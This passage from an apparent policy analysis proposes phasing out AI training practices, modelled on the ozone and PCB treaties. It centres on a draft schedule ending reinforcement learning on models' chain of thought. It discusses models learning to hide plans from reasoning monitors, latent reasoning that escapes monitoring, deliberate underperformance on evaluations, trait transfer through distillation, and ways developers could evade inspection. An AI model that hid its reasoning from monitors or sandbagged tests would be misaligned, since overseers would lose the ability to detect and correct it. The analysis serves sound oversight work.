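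Other proposals are narrower. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill to protect joint work on security risks. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that state governments can already authorise safety coordination. Since 1943, courts have held that federal antitrust law does not apply to conduct that a state requires or permits, and later cases added that the state must actively supervise that conduct. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

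A phase-out set by statute avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that stops a practice because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its rivals. Rivals are also allowed to lobby together for such a law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is the companies' most formal agreement. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia promised four layers of control over frontier models: controls during training and use, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead,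 project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not name any practice that companies must stop. It might still have legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about what they do.

#### National law

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach human level. A strict official could argue that today's best models already qualify.

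The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. A person who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The bill combines an immediate ban with a moratorium and has no dated steps. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, which is one useful piece of a phase-out treaty.

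Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It will lapse when that Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh notes, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each.

Amodei's November essay outlines what a law should contain, including a waiting period for new models. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some AI laws are already in force, including the EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier models. They mainly require developers to assess and report risks, and neither sets an end date for a training practice.

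#### International texts

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The governments include Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating models, faster reporting of incidents and safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. That ability would help an inspector who had to stop a forbidden training run, although the declaration itself does not forbid any runs.

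It mentions a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", led by Nordic governments, as part of the groundwork. Britain wants to go further in 2027, when it chairs the G20. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a useful forum because both the United States and China belong to it, though it works by consensus and makes no binding law.

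| Text | Form in December 2026 | Does it bind anyone in law? |
|---|---|---|
| September calls to slow down | Essay and public replies | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Bill before Congress | No, unless enacted |
| Amodei's outline | Essay; Anthropic follows parts of it by choice | No |
| Paris Declaration | Political declaration | No |
| Call for Control | Political appeal | No |
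| Manchester Compact | Proposal for 2027 | No |

The ozone negotiations also began without binding limits. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments only to research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But the convention was already a treaty with a procedure for adding binding protocols, and the largest CFC producers took part. None of the AI texts has such a procedure yet. Adding one to the Manchester Compact would probably be more useful than another list of principles.

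### Withdrawal and expiry

A right to withdraw makes governments more willing to join an agreement but less willing to rely on it, because other members can leave too. Treaties have handled this tradeoff in very different ways.

| Treaty | Planned length | How a member leaves | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, no reason needed; the treaty then ends for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
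| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made permanent | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many members dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | One year's notice, after four years | Nobody has left |
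| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year's notice, after three years | The United States has left twice |

What a member loses by leaving seems to matter more than the terms of exit. The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, in the last two rows, have almost the same exit clause but opposite histories of withdrawal. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would face the trade bans on non-members, while a country that leaves the Paris Agreement loses no benefit that the agreement controls.

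Finke's paper is about an agreement among NATO countries and China to cap training compute. It recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the cap could safely rise. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

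The four months in the withdrawal clause address the fear that a country outside the agreement will obtain enough chips to train at the cap and start building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members could be free of the limits before the outsider finished. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the clause.

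A notice period for withdrawal works less well against a member that wants to race. It already has its chips and data centres, so it can spend the period preparing and start training on the day it leaves. The notice then serves mainly to warn the other members. They would need inspections to continue, and the departing member to remain bound by its duties, until the period ends. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has a stronger version of this rule, under which a country that is at war when its 12-month notice period ends stays bound until it is no longer at war.

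Finke acknowledges a weakness in the expiry date. If developers expect the agreement to lapse, they will use its last years to get ready, and lobbyists will know exactly when to apply pressure. The agreement also lapses by default, so a country that wants the limits gone can end them by refusing every proposal. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely. This would help, provided the group included the countries with the most chips.

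A phase-out depends less than a compute cap does on a decision about when to lift it. A cap uses compute as a proxy for a danger that better safety methods might reduce, so someone has to decide when the cap should end. A phase-out can end in a permanent ban on the listed practice, as it did for CFCs. Periodic reviews may remove the practice from the list if the evidence changes, but the ban continues if the members do nothing.

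Members would still need a way to deter withdrawal. They could stop selling chips to a country that leaves and keep models trained there after its withdrawal out of their markets. Under its nuclear trade agreements, the United States can also demand equipment back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends inspections. Collecting a hundred thousand chips from an unwilling government is hardly realistic, so some researchers have proposed building the remedy into the hardware. Members would jointly hold the keys to one another's AI chips, and any member could halt another country's training by withholding its own key. Finke hopes for such a system but plans for a world without it, in which the main penalty for breaking an agreement is losing a good reputation.

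## Dealing with existing stocks, released models and know-how

Even if every country joins a phase-out and stays in it, whatever people made before the deadline still exists. For CFCs, this remaining stock is called the bank, and it is held in old foam, refrigerators and air conditioners. In the early 1970s, most CFCs went into spray cans and solvents and reached the air almost at once. Manufacturers later gave up those uses but kept sealing the gas into insulation and cooling circuits, which release it over decades. The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption, so letting an old refrigerator leak does not violate it.

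### CFC banks

Scientists estimate the bank in two ways, according to MIT News. The first is to subtract the gas that has reached the air from all the gas ever made. Small errors matter a great deal because the bank is the difference between two large numbers. If factories made 100 units and 90 escaped, give or take 5, the bank could be from 5 to 15 units. Recent international assessments that used this method implied that no CFC banks were left. The second is to add up what companies report selling for each use and estimate how fast each kind of equipment leaks.

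*Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* combined the two and found larger banks than those assessments had. If nobody recovers the gas, its release could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would. For comparison, the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat expects the Kigali Amendment to prevent the equivalent of more than 80 billion tonnes by 2050.

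The bank of CFC-11, meaning the gas held in existing products, empties slowly. Before the hidden production in China began, about 54,000 tonnes escaped each year, presumably nearly all of it from old products. If those products lost 3.5 per cent of their gas a year, they held about 1.5 million tonnes, which would take 20 years to halve.

To empty the bank faster, people have to collect the gas one machine at a time. A technician can pump refrigerant out of a cooling circuit into a cylinder. Recycling plants shred whole refrigerators in a sealed chamber to capture the gas in the foam, but foam from the walls of buildings usually ends up in rubble. Incinerators, cement kilns or plasma furnaces then break down the collected gas. The treaty's experts expect them to destroy at least 99.99 per cent of gas supplied in concentrated form.

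Burning a tonne of recovered refrigerant costs several thousand dollars, but collecting it can cost far more. If a plant spends $15 on each refrigerator and recovers 300 grams of gas from its foam, collecting a tonne costs $50,000. The Multilateral Fund is helping 127 developing countries to list their unwanted gas and plan how to collect, transport and dispose of it, so in much of the world this work has barely started.

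### The PCB deadlines

The Stockholm Convention also sets dates for existing stock: its members are supposed to take equipment containing PCBs out of use by 2025 and manage the waste safely by 2028. But Harte (2025), in *PCBs elimination goals under the scope of the Stockholm Convention*, summarises this as a duty to make "determined efforts", so a country can miss a date without clearly breaking the convention.

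The work starts with testing the oil in each transformer. If the oil contains more than 50 parts per million of PCBs, the owner should label the transformer and eventually replace it. Specialists burn the oil at more than 1,100°C or strip out the chlorine with sodium, then clean the metal for recycling. Disposal commonly costs a few thousand dollars a tonne, and countries without a suitable plant also have to ship the waste abroad.

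Most countries missed the 2025 date. UNDP's *Eliminating polychlorinated biphenyls* (2025) reports that many contaminated transformers are still running, often because rules on testing and reporting are missing or unenforced. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) cites a UN estimate that only 30 per cent of countries were on track for the two goals.

By 2020, governments had reported disposing of 581,240 tonnes of PCB waste, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Progress towards PCB Elimination*. Factories had made a total of between 1.05 and 1.51 million tonnes of PCBs. The share disposed of is likely lower than the 38 to 56 per cent obtained by dividing these figures, because the waste probably includes oil and equipment with only traces of PCBs. The next global progress report is due in 2027 (UNITAR's *Making visible the legacy of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs)*).

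Many governments can't remove their PCBs because they don't know how much they have or where it is. The Hill's *Nations lag on global commitments to eliminate hazardous PCB compounds* reports that this is true of 42 per cent of the Stockholm Convention's members. Czechia and Ontario, by contrast, cut their stocks of pure PCBs by 99 per cent in ten years. An AI law could require developers to take an inventory first, while they still have records of which models they trained with the listed practice and where the copies are.

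### Models, weights and methods

Phasing out an AI practice would leave three kinds of stock: the models developers had already trained with it, public copies of any weights (a model's parameters) they had released, and the published methods.

| Stock | What a law could require | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Models a developer still holds | Retirement by a set date, retraining without the practice, access for approved users only, secure storage | Copies that staff or thieves have taken; text the model has already written |
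| Released weights | Removal from hosting sites, refusal by cloud companies to run them, no further releases | Copies on private machines |
| Published methods | No use in covered training runs, limits on publishing improvements | What people have already read |

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete models it had developed from customers' photos, after accusing it of misleading them about face recognition. Retiring a frontier model would cost much more. Nobody knows how to remove the effects of one stage of training and keep everything else, but a developer can return to a checkpoint from before the practice began and retrain from there. If the practice is grading the chain of thought, the developer could usually keep the results of pretraining.

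Inspectors would struggle to confirm that a company had deleted a model. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves more copies along the way. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government might destroy every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so.

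Deletion would also prevent researchers from studying how the practice affected these models, so secure storage seems a better default for most of them. The developer would stop offering the model to customers, keep the weights on machines with no internet connection, and let approved researchers study it there. A model that is merely harder to monitor could stay in service for a notice period while hospitals and other customers switch.

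Released weights are harder to contain, because running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Even MIRI's very strict proposed agreement would leave 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model, so someone could still run one of the best open models in private.

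Removing weights from hosting sites would still stop most businesses from using them, since few would build a product on an illegal model. It would do little to stop a criminal who had saved a copy. People can also copy a model any number of times, whereas a CFC bank shrinks as it leaks.

Published methods are the hardest stock to control, but often the least worrying. Any chemist can look up how to make CFC-12, but the ozone treaty still works because making CFC-12 by the tonne takes a plant, raw materials and customers. Similarly, AI researchers will still know how to score a chain of thought, but a ban on the practice can succeed if inspectors watch the large training runs where scoring matters most. This reasoning doesn't apply to methods that need little equipment, such as the further training that removes a released model's refusals.

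### How distillation passes on traits

Old models can also affect new ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher has learned to hide its plans, a student that imitates its reasoning will probably learn to do the same.

Traits can even pass through data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who published their results in *Nature* in April 2026, called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the basic experiment:

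1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it to love owls.
2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. Researchers usually filter out any answer that refers to the trait.
3. They train a student on the remaining answers. The student usually starts as a copy of the model that the teacher came from.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

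Cloud and colleagues found that the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. They also tried a teacher that had learned to write insecure code and had started giving harmful answers on other subjects. Students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

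The comparison with normal teachers matters because training on thousands of number lists might change a model whatever the teacher was like. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses the same kind of control with three small open models. It extends the design to favourite actors and politicians, and to chess moves as well as numbers.

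A reviewer who reads the training data won't find the trait, because people can't see the patterns that carry it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) warns that a transfer could therefore happen by accident. But the effect seems fragile, according to work cited in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). It appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model.

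This is only partly reassuring, because a developer's new model often shares a base with an older one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a broad range of subjects. The teacher may not have to write the data, since in another method researchers use a teacher with the trait only to select examples from an existing dataset.

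These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, so they don't show whether a model could pass on a habit of hiding plans through lists of numbers. A new model could more obviously pick up the habit by copying an older model's reasoning, and that risk is enough to justify a rule. A law could treat training on the outputs of a model made with the listed practice as the practice itself, and require developers to record which models wrote or selected their training data. The rule would need a limit, because text from older models is so common online that banning every trace of it would affect almost every new model. Drafters could restrict the rule to outputs that a developer generates or buys for training.

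### How quickly a fixed compute limit fails

The cost of recreating an AI capability falls every year, whereas a company that wanted to make CFCs again would pay about as much for a plant this year as last year. Existing models are part of the reason AI capabilities become cheaper to recreate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train.

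Estimates of the overall rate vary widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 44, or about 1.9 a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability and estimated a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

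Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress across all stages of training is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2× and 50×. The highest estimate, 60× a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute, which is close to what a regulator needs to know, but it depends on weightings that the analyst chose by judgement.

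Suppose a capability takes C operations to train today, a law caps training at L, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The cap contains the capability for

years = log (C ÷ L) / log r.

If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the cap is 10²⁴, the cap lasts for log 100 / log 10 = 2 years at Epoch AI's best guess. The last column of the table shows when someone could train the same capability in a year on one fast gaming card, which can do about 3 × 10²¹ useful operations in that time.

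| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until it fits under the cap | Years until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | 7.2 | 16 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Barnett expects limits based on compute to become infeasible if a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. The cap counts operations, so better chips don't change how soon a dangerous model can be trained within it, but they do let more people afford a run that exceeds it. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year and a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year, the cost falls by a factor of 13 a year. A run that costs $100 million today would cost about $590,000 in two years and $46,000 in three.

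Running models gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

The dates in the table are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two, and the estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1 to 300 a year. Patel and Han's low figure leaves out reinforcement learning and comes from training runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP.

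There is also some evidence that a cap would slow the decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer. In a comparison that Epoch AI reports, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If large runs produce most of the gains, a cap that keeps runs small would last longer than the table shows. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³.

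Other considerations suggest a cap would fail sooner. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would spend the time under a pretraining limit finding better ways to train. If Patel and Han are right that most gains come from data, restricting algorithm research would also leave the larger source of gains unrestricted, and many of the improved datasets are already public.

### Permanent removal, retirement at the frontier and delay

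Even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed cap would last only about seven years, so it can't remove a capability permanently. A government could lower the cap each year to keep up, but if the compute needed fell tenfold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²¹ after three years, which would prohibit anyone from repeating the training of AlphaFold 2. People could also keep using the models they already had.

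The falling cost weakens a rule against a *method* much less at the frontier. A developer who grades only final answers complies with a ban on grading the chain of thought, however cheap training becomes. Frontier companies tend to spend more on each generation, so the most capable models will probably stay with a few developers that inspectors can find. Smaller groups would escape the rule, but mostly with models as capable as the frontier models of a few years earlier.

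How much that matters depends on the harm. An old model with unreliable reasoning adds little to the worry that the strongest models are becoming too hard to oversee. But a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon will be as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026, unless defences have improved by then.

A temporary limit can still allow time to build those defences. Two years might be enough to fix a great deal of vulnerable software or develop better monitors, though probably not to prepare for every engineered disease. Barnett rates both developing and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and advises governments to act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Barnett's organisation wants a halt, but this judgement is hard to dispute for released weights. The schedule should therefore start with a limit on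 releasing models made with the listed practice, since a developer can still retire a model that nobody else has.

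## A worked example: ending reinforcement learning on the chain of thought

Developers could probably give up grading the chain of thought more easily than any other candidate practice, because they can score final answers instead. If the parts of a phase-out don't fit together here, they are unlikely to work for practices that are harder to give up. Some companies say they already avoid grading the chain of thought, so whoever drafts the phase-out can start from their wording.

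### What companies say and what has happened

Anthropic (2025) revised the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports the model's test results, to clarify that the company was still "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". OpenAI has made a similar commitment. The industry's shared wording is weaker, because the Frontier Model Forum asks developers, "where appropriate", to avoid training the reasoning for purposes other than improving outputs and actions. That exception would allow almost any grading of the reasoning, since a developer can nearly always say it wanted better outputs.

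Even a firm policy has not prevented all reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's August 2026 estimates of how often it trained on episodes in which the reward calculation had access to the reasoning.

| Model | Share of reinforcement-learning episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
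| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are minimums. Anthropic says it has several times believed it had removed almost all the leaks, then found more. According to thezvi, it also believes the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview. Webull reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1 per cent.

Drafters have less legal wording to copy. The closest example is the forum proposal in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, which would limit what a model can hide from a monitor and leave the training method to the developer. One participant in that discussion doubted that anyone could write a binding rule against training on the chain of thought, because the idea is too vague to enforce consistently. A drafter can answer part of this objection by basing the rule on what the training software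 did rather than what the developer intended.

### The controlled quantity and the schedule

The schedule that follows is an illustration. Nobody has published how much of this training the whole industry does or how fast each company could stop, so every number in italics is assumed. The draft limits this quantity:

share = reinforcement-learning compute spent on episodes whose reward calculation read the chain of thought ÷ all the developer's reinforcement-learning compute.

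Anthropic counts episodes, but a developer could lower that count by grading fewer, longer ones. If 10% of episodes are graded and each uses three times as much compute as an ungraded one, graded episodes account for 30 ÷ (30 + 90), or 25%, of the compute.

An episode counts if the reward calculation receives any of the reasoning, even if the score seems unaffected. Checking whether the reward changes may not be enough. Redwood Research explains that OpenAI's comparison of graders with and without the reasoning could have missed a grader that changed its score one time in a hundred.

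The draft's one exception is for penalties on length alone, which developers would still have to report. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) includes compressed reasoning among the ways a chain of thought can become less monitorable, so the draft may need to drop this exception.

In the baseline year, a hypothetical developer called Alder used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning every six months and graded the chain of thought in 20% of it, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the draft, Alder must freeze that share, cut it twice and end the practice after 18 months. Alder's total reinforcement learning compute keeps growing in the meantime.

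| Months after the freeze begins | Limit, as % of baseline | Permitted share | Alder's total, 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowance by share alone, 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowance with a ceiling, 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | *100%* | 20% | *40* | 8 | 4 |
| 6 to 12 | *50%* | 10% | *60* | 6 | 2 |
| 12 to 18 | *25%* | 5% | *80* | 4 | 1 |
| After 18 | *0%* | 0% | Any | 0 | 0 |

If the draft limited only the share, Alder could still grade 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the last six months, as much as before the freeze, even with its permitted share cut by 75 per cent. The old American rule on average lead content had the same flaw. The draft therefore adds a ceiling that applies the same percentages to the baseline *amount*, and Alder must meet whichever limit is lower. This reduces its total allowance over the 18 months from 18 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

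### The remaining parts

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage | General-purpose models at least as capable as the best public model of *6 months* earlier, including internal models |
| Baseline | The developer's share and amount in the *12 months* before anyone published the draft; zero if it can't document them |
| Research exemption | Named experiments on models at least *12 months* behind the frontier, using at most *0.5%* of baseline reinforcement-learning compute; permission expires after *12 months* |
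| Smaller developers | Free detection software and a free first audit for companies with fewer than *100* staff, but no extra time |
| Records | Developers keep reward code, grader inputs, checkpoints and job records for *3 years*, starting *12 months* before the freeze |
| Inspection | Inspectors replay *200* random episodes from each covered run, plus at least *1* from every kind of task |
| Accidents | Developers report them within *14 days*; no penalty below *0.1%* of a run's compute; from *1%*, they retrain from before the exposure |
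| Penalties | Nobody may use or release the model until the developer has retrained it; for concealment, a fine of up to *10%* of yearly revenue |
| Review | Every *6 months* a panel may bring steps forward or lower the accident limits, but may not loosen anything |

A new company has a baseline of zero, so it never gets an allowance. This is fair because it doesn't need the practice and can grade answers instead of chains of thought from the start.

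The research exemption gives Alder 10²⁴ FLOP every six months. Bakker and Anwar's own method shows why an exemption is needed. They reward a model for reasoning that has high mutual information with its output, meaning that the reasoning greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. If four answers seem equally likely (2 bits of uncertainty) and the reasoning narrows them to two (1 bit), the mutual information is 1 bit. The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

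The draft would forbid this method in ordinary training because the reward depends on the chain of thought. The exemption would let researchers keep testing it. If it also works on frontier models, lawmakers would have a good reason to permit it, which the panel couldn't do alone.

Helping smaller developers can take little effort. Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the leak in its earlier models with a few person-hours of work and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks. Free software would spare smaller developers most of that work.

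Inspectors would need about 3,000 random samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding an error that affects 0.1 per cent of episodes. Sampling each kind of task separately should work better. Anthropic, quoted in the comments on Redwood's post, says one leak affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and some science and maths problems. If every episode of one kind exposes the reasoning, inspectors need only one sample of that kind to find the fault.

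Inspectors should read the samples on the developer's premises. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* stresses the importance of protecting exact reasoning traces, because others can use them to copy a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum also declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning, because a public audience would give developers a reason to tidy it up.

If the shares of episodes in Anthropic's table are close to the shares of compute, the accident rule would have affected all five entries, because each exceeds 0.1 per cent. The leaks in Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have required retraining. Retraining is harsh but feasible if the developer finds the fault early. When Anthropic discovered that a faulty dataset had taught an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave, it restarted training from a point before this had happened.

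Nobody knows whether 0.1 per cent is safe. Redwood guesses that the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have covered ten trillion tokens. If so, a leak of 0.1 per cent would expose ten billion tokens, plausibly more than most published experiments used to study how quickly training damages the reasoning.

Fines based on compute would be too small to deter a large company. Exceeding the limit by 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. A frontier developer would lose far more if it couldn't use a finished model.

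### Four failures and the amendments they need

#### Pressure through graded answers

Suppose Alder ends reinforcement learning on the chain of thought on time and grades only answers, but its models' reasoning still becomes less informative. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that spillover from training on answers, more than the accidental leaks, explains why Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's do.

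A breach here wouldn't appear in any log, so the first amendment adds a test. Every six months, an outside evaluator fine-tunes a copy of each covered model to carry out a harmful side task in secret, then measures how often a monitor that reads the reasoning catches the model. Redwood Research recommends some fine-tuning because the model might otherwise perform badly on purpose. If the catch rate falls more than 5 percentage points below that of Alder's best earlier model, Alder can't use the new model for research until the rate recovers. Comparing with the best earlier model prevents a series of small declines from adding up unnoticed.

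The evaluator should also measure how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) treated poor control as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will find it hard to hide a plan there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) later found that reinforcement learning and training on data from other models can each increase this control. The amendment therefore also covers training on the outputs of a model made in breach of the schedule.

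#### Mislabelled logs

Alder could lower its reported share without changing its training. If it labels 20 × 10²⁵ FLOP of customer traffic as reinforcement learning in each half of the baseline year, its total doubles and its share falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Doing this during the freeze would lower Alder's own limit. Doing it after the freeze would make its share look compliant, but Alder would still have to meet the ceiling on the amount.

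A worse trick is to label a graded run as evaluation or customer service, so that inspectors never sample it. Labels can also be wrong by mistake. According to thezvi, Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges from a supplier of human feedback without its biological safeguards for almost a year, because the traffic was flagged as "internal use".

The second amendment lets inspectors sample any job on the developer's chips, whatever its label, and counts unexplained compute as graded. If Alder's chips perform 2 × 10²⁷ operations every six months for all purposes, an unexplained 1% is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, half of all its graded compute in a baseline period. The records would therefore need to explain all but about 0.1% of the compute.

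That seems achievable for a company that already monitors its training closely. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has improved its log collection and added a system that checks for problems at every token a model produces. An inspector could compare those records with the job list.

#### A move to latent reasoning

Alder's next model does most of its reasoning in internal numbers and writes little for a grader to read. Its share is therefore zero, which counts as full compliance on this measure.

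The concerns about Astra suggest that this could happen even if nobody set out to avoid the rule. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

The Frontier Model Forum already prefers designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". The third amendment makes this preference binding by capping serial depth at *50,000* under Redwood's counting rules. The cap lapses for any design in which a monitor catches as much from the internal states as it would from text.

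Redwood suggests that outside evaluators could check the depth by interviewing staff, with a way for employees to report false answers. The company might then not have to show the evaluators its design. That would suit a voluntary scheme, but an inspector enforcing a legal limit should be able to see the code. The amendment also requires AI agents to communicate with each other in readable text. Agents can share parts of their internal memory with little increase in measured depth, so the depth limit alone would not prevent this.

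One forum participant thought designs with unlimited depth were suitable for a ban because they can be defined precisely in mathematical terms, whereas written reasoning that gradually becomes uninterpretable is harder to define. The draft has to use the monitoring test for such reasoning, and for designs that stay below the depth limit but still reduce monitorability.

#### A rival abroad that does not comply

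A foreign competitor keeps grading its models' reasoning and says this improves the models. If the practice saved 20% of the compute needed to reach a given ability, the competitor would be about two months ahead, by the same calculation used for other compute penalties. Alder would ask the government to suspend the schedule.

The draft should not give Alder an automatic right to suspend the rules. The rival would gain a modest lead and might make its own models harder to supervise, so the benefit of copying it would not justify the risk. Such a right would also give Alder a reason to exaggerate what competitors were doing.

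The fourth amendment requires anyone who sells or hosts a covered foreign model to provide the same training records. It also counts training by Alder's foreign subsidiaries towards Alder's limits. The amendment would reach a company that wants customers in the member countries, but not a military developer with no interest in exports or someone who downloads foreign weights and runs them privately, and only other governments could close those gaps.

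### Compared with an immediate ban and a results rule

Anthropic and OpenAI say they avoid deliberately grading the chain of thought, so their baselines would consist mostly of accidental grading. The freeze would let them repeat it for six months. The schedule would allow Alder another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of graded training that an immediate ban would prevent. At the pace of 2025 and early 2026, about thirteen models would set new capability records during those 18 months.

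Stopping quickly also seems practical. In August 2026, OpenAI paused all reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to improve its safeguards, according to TheNote's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A ban on one way of calculating rewards would be permanent, but it would leave most reinforcement learning untouched.

For this practice, a ban looks better than the schedule, provided that record-keeping starts first. The government could require records for a year, then prohibit grading in all new training runs. It could drop the freeze and the two cuts, but it would still need the research exemption and the accident rule.

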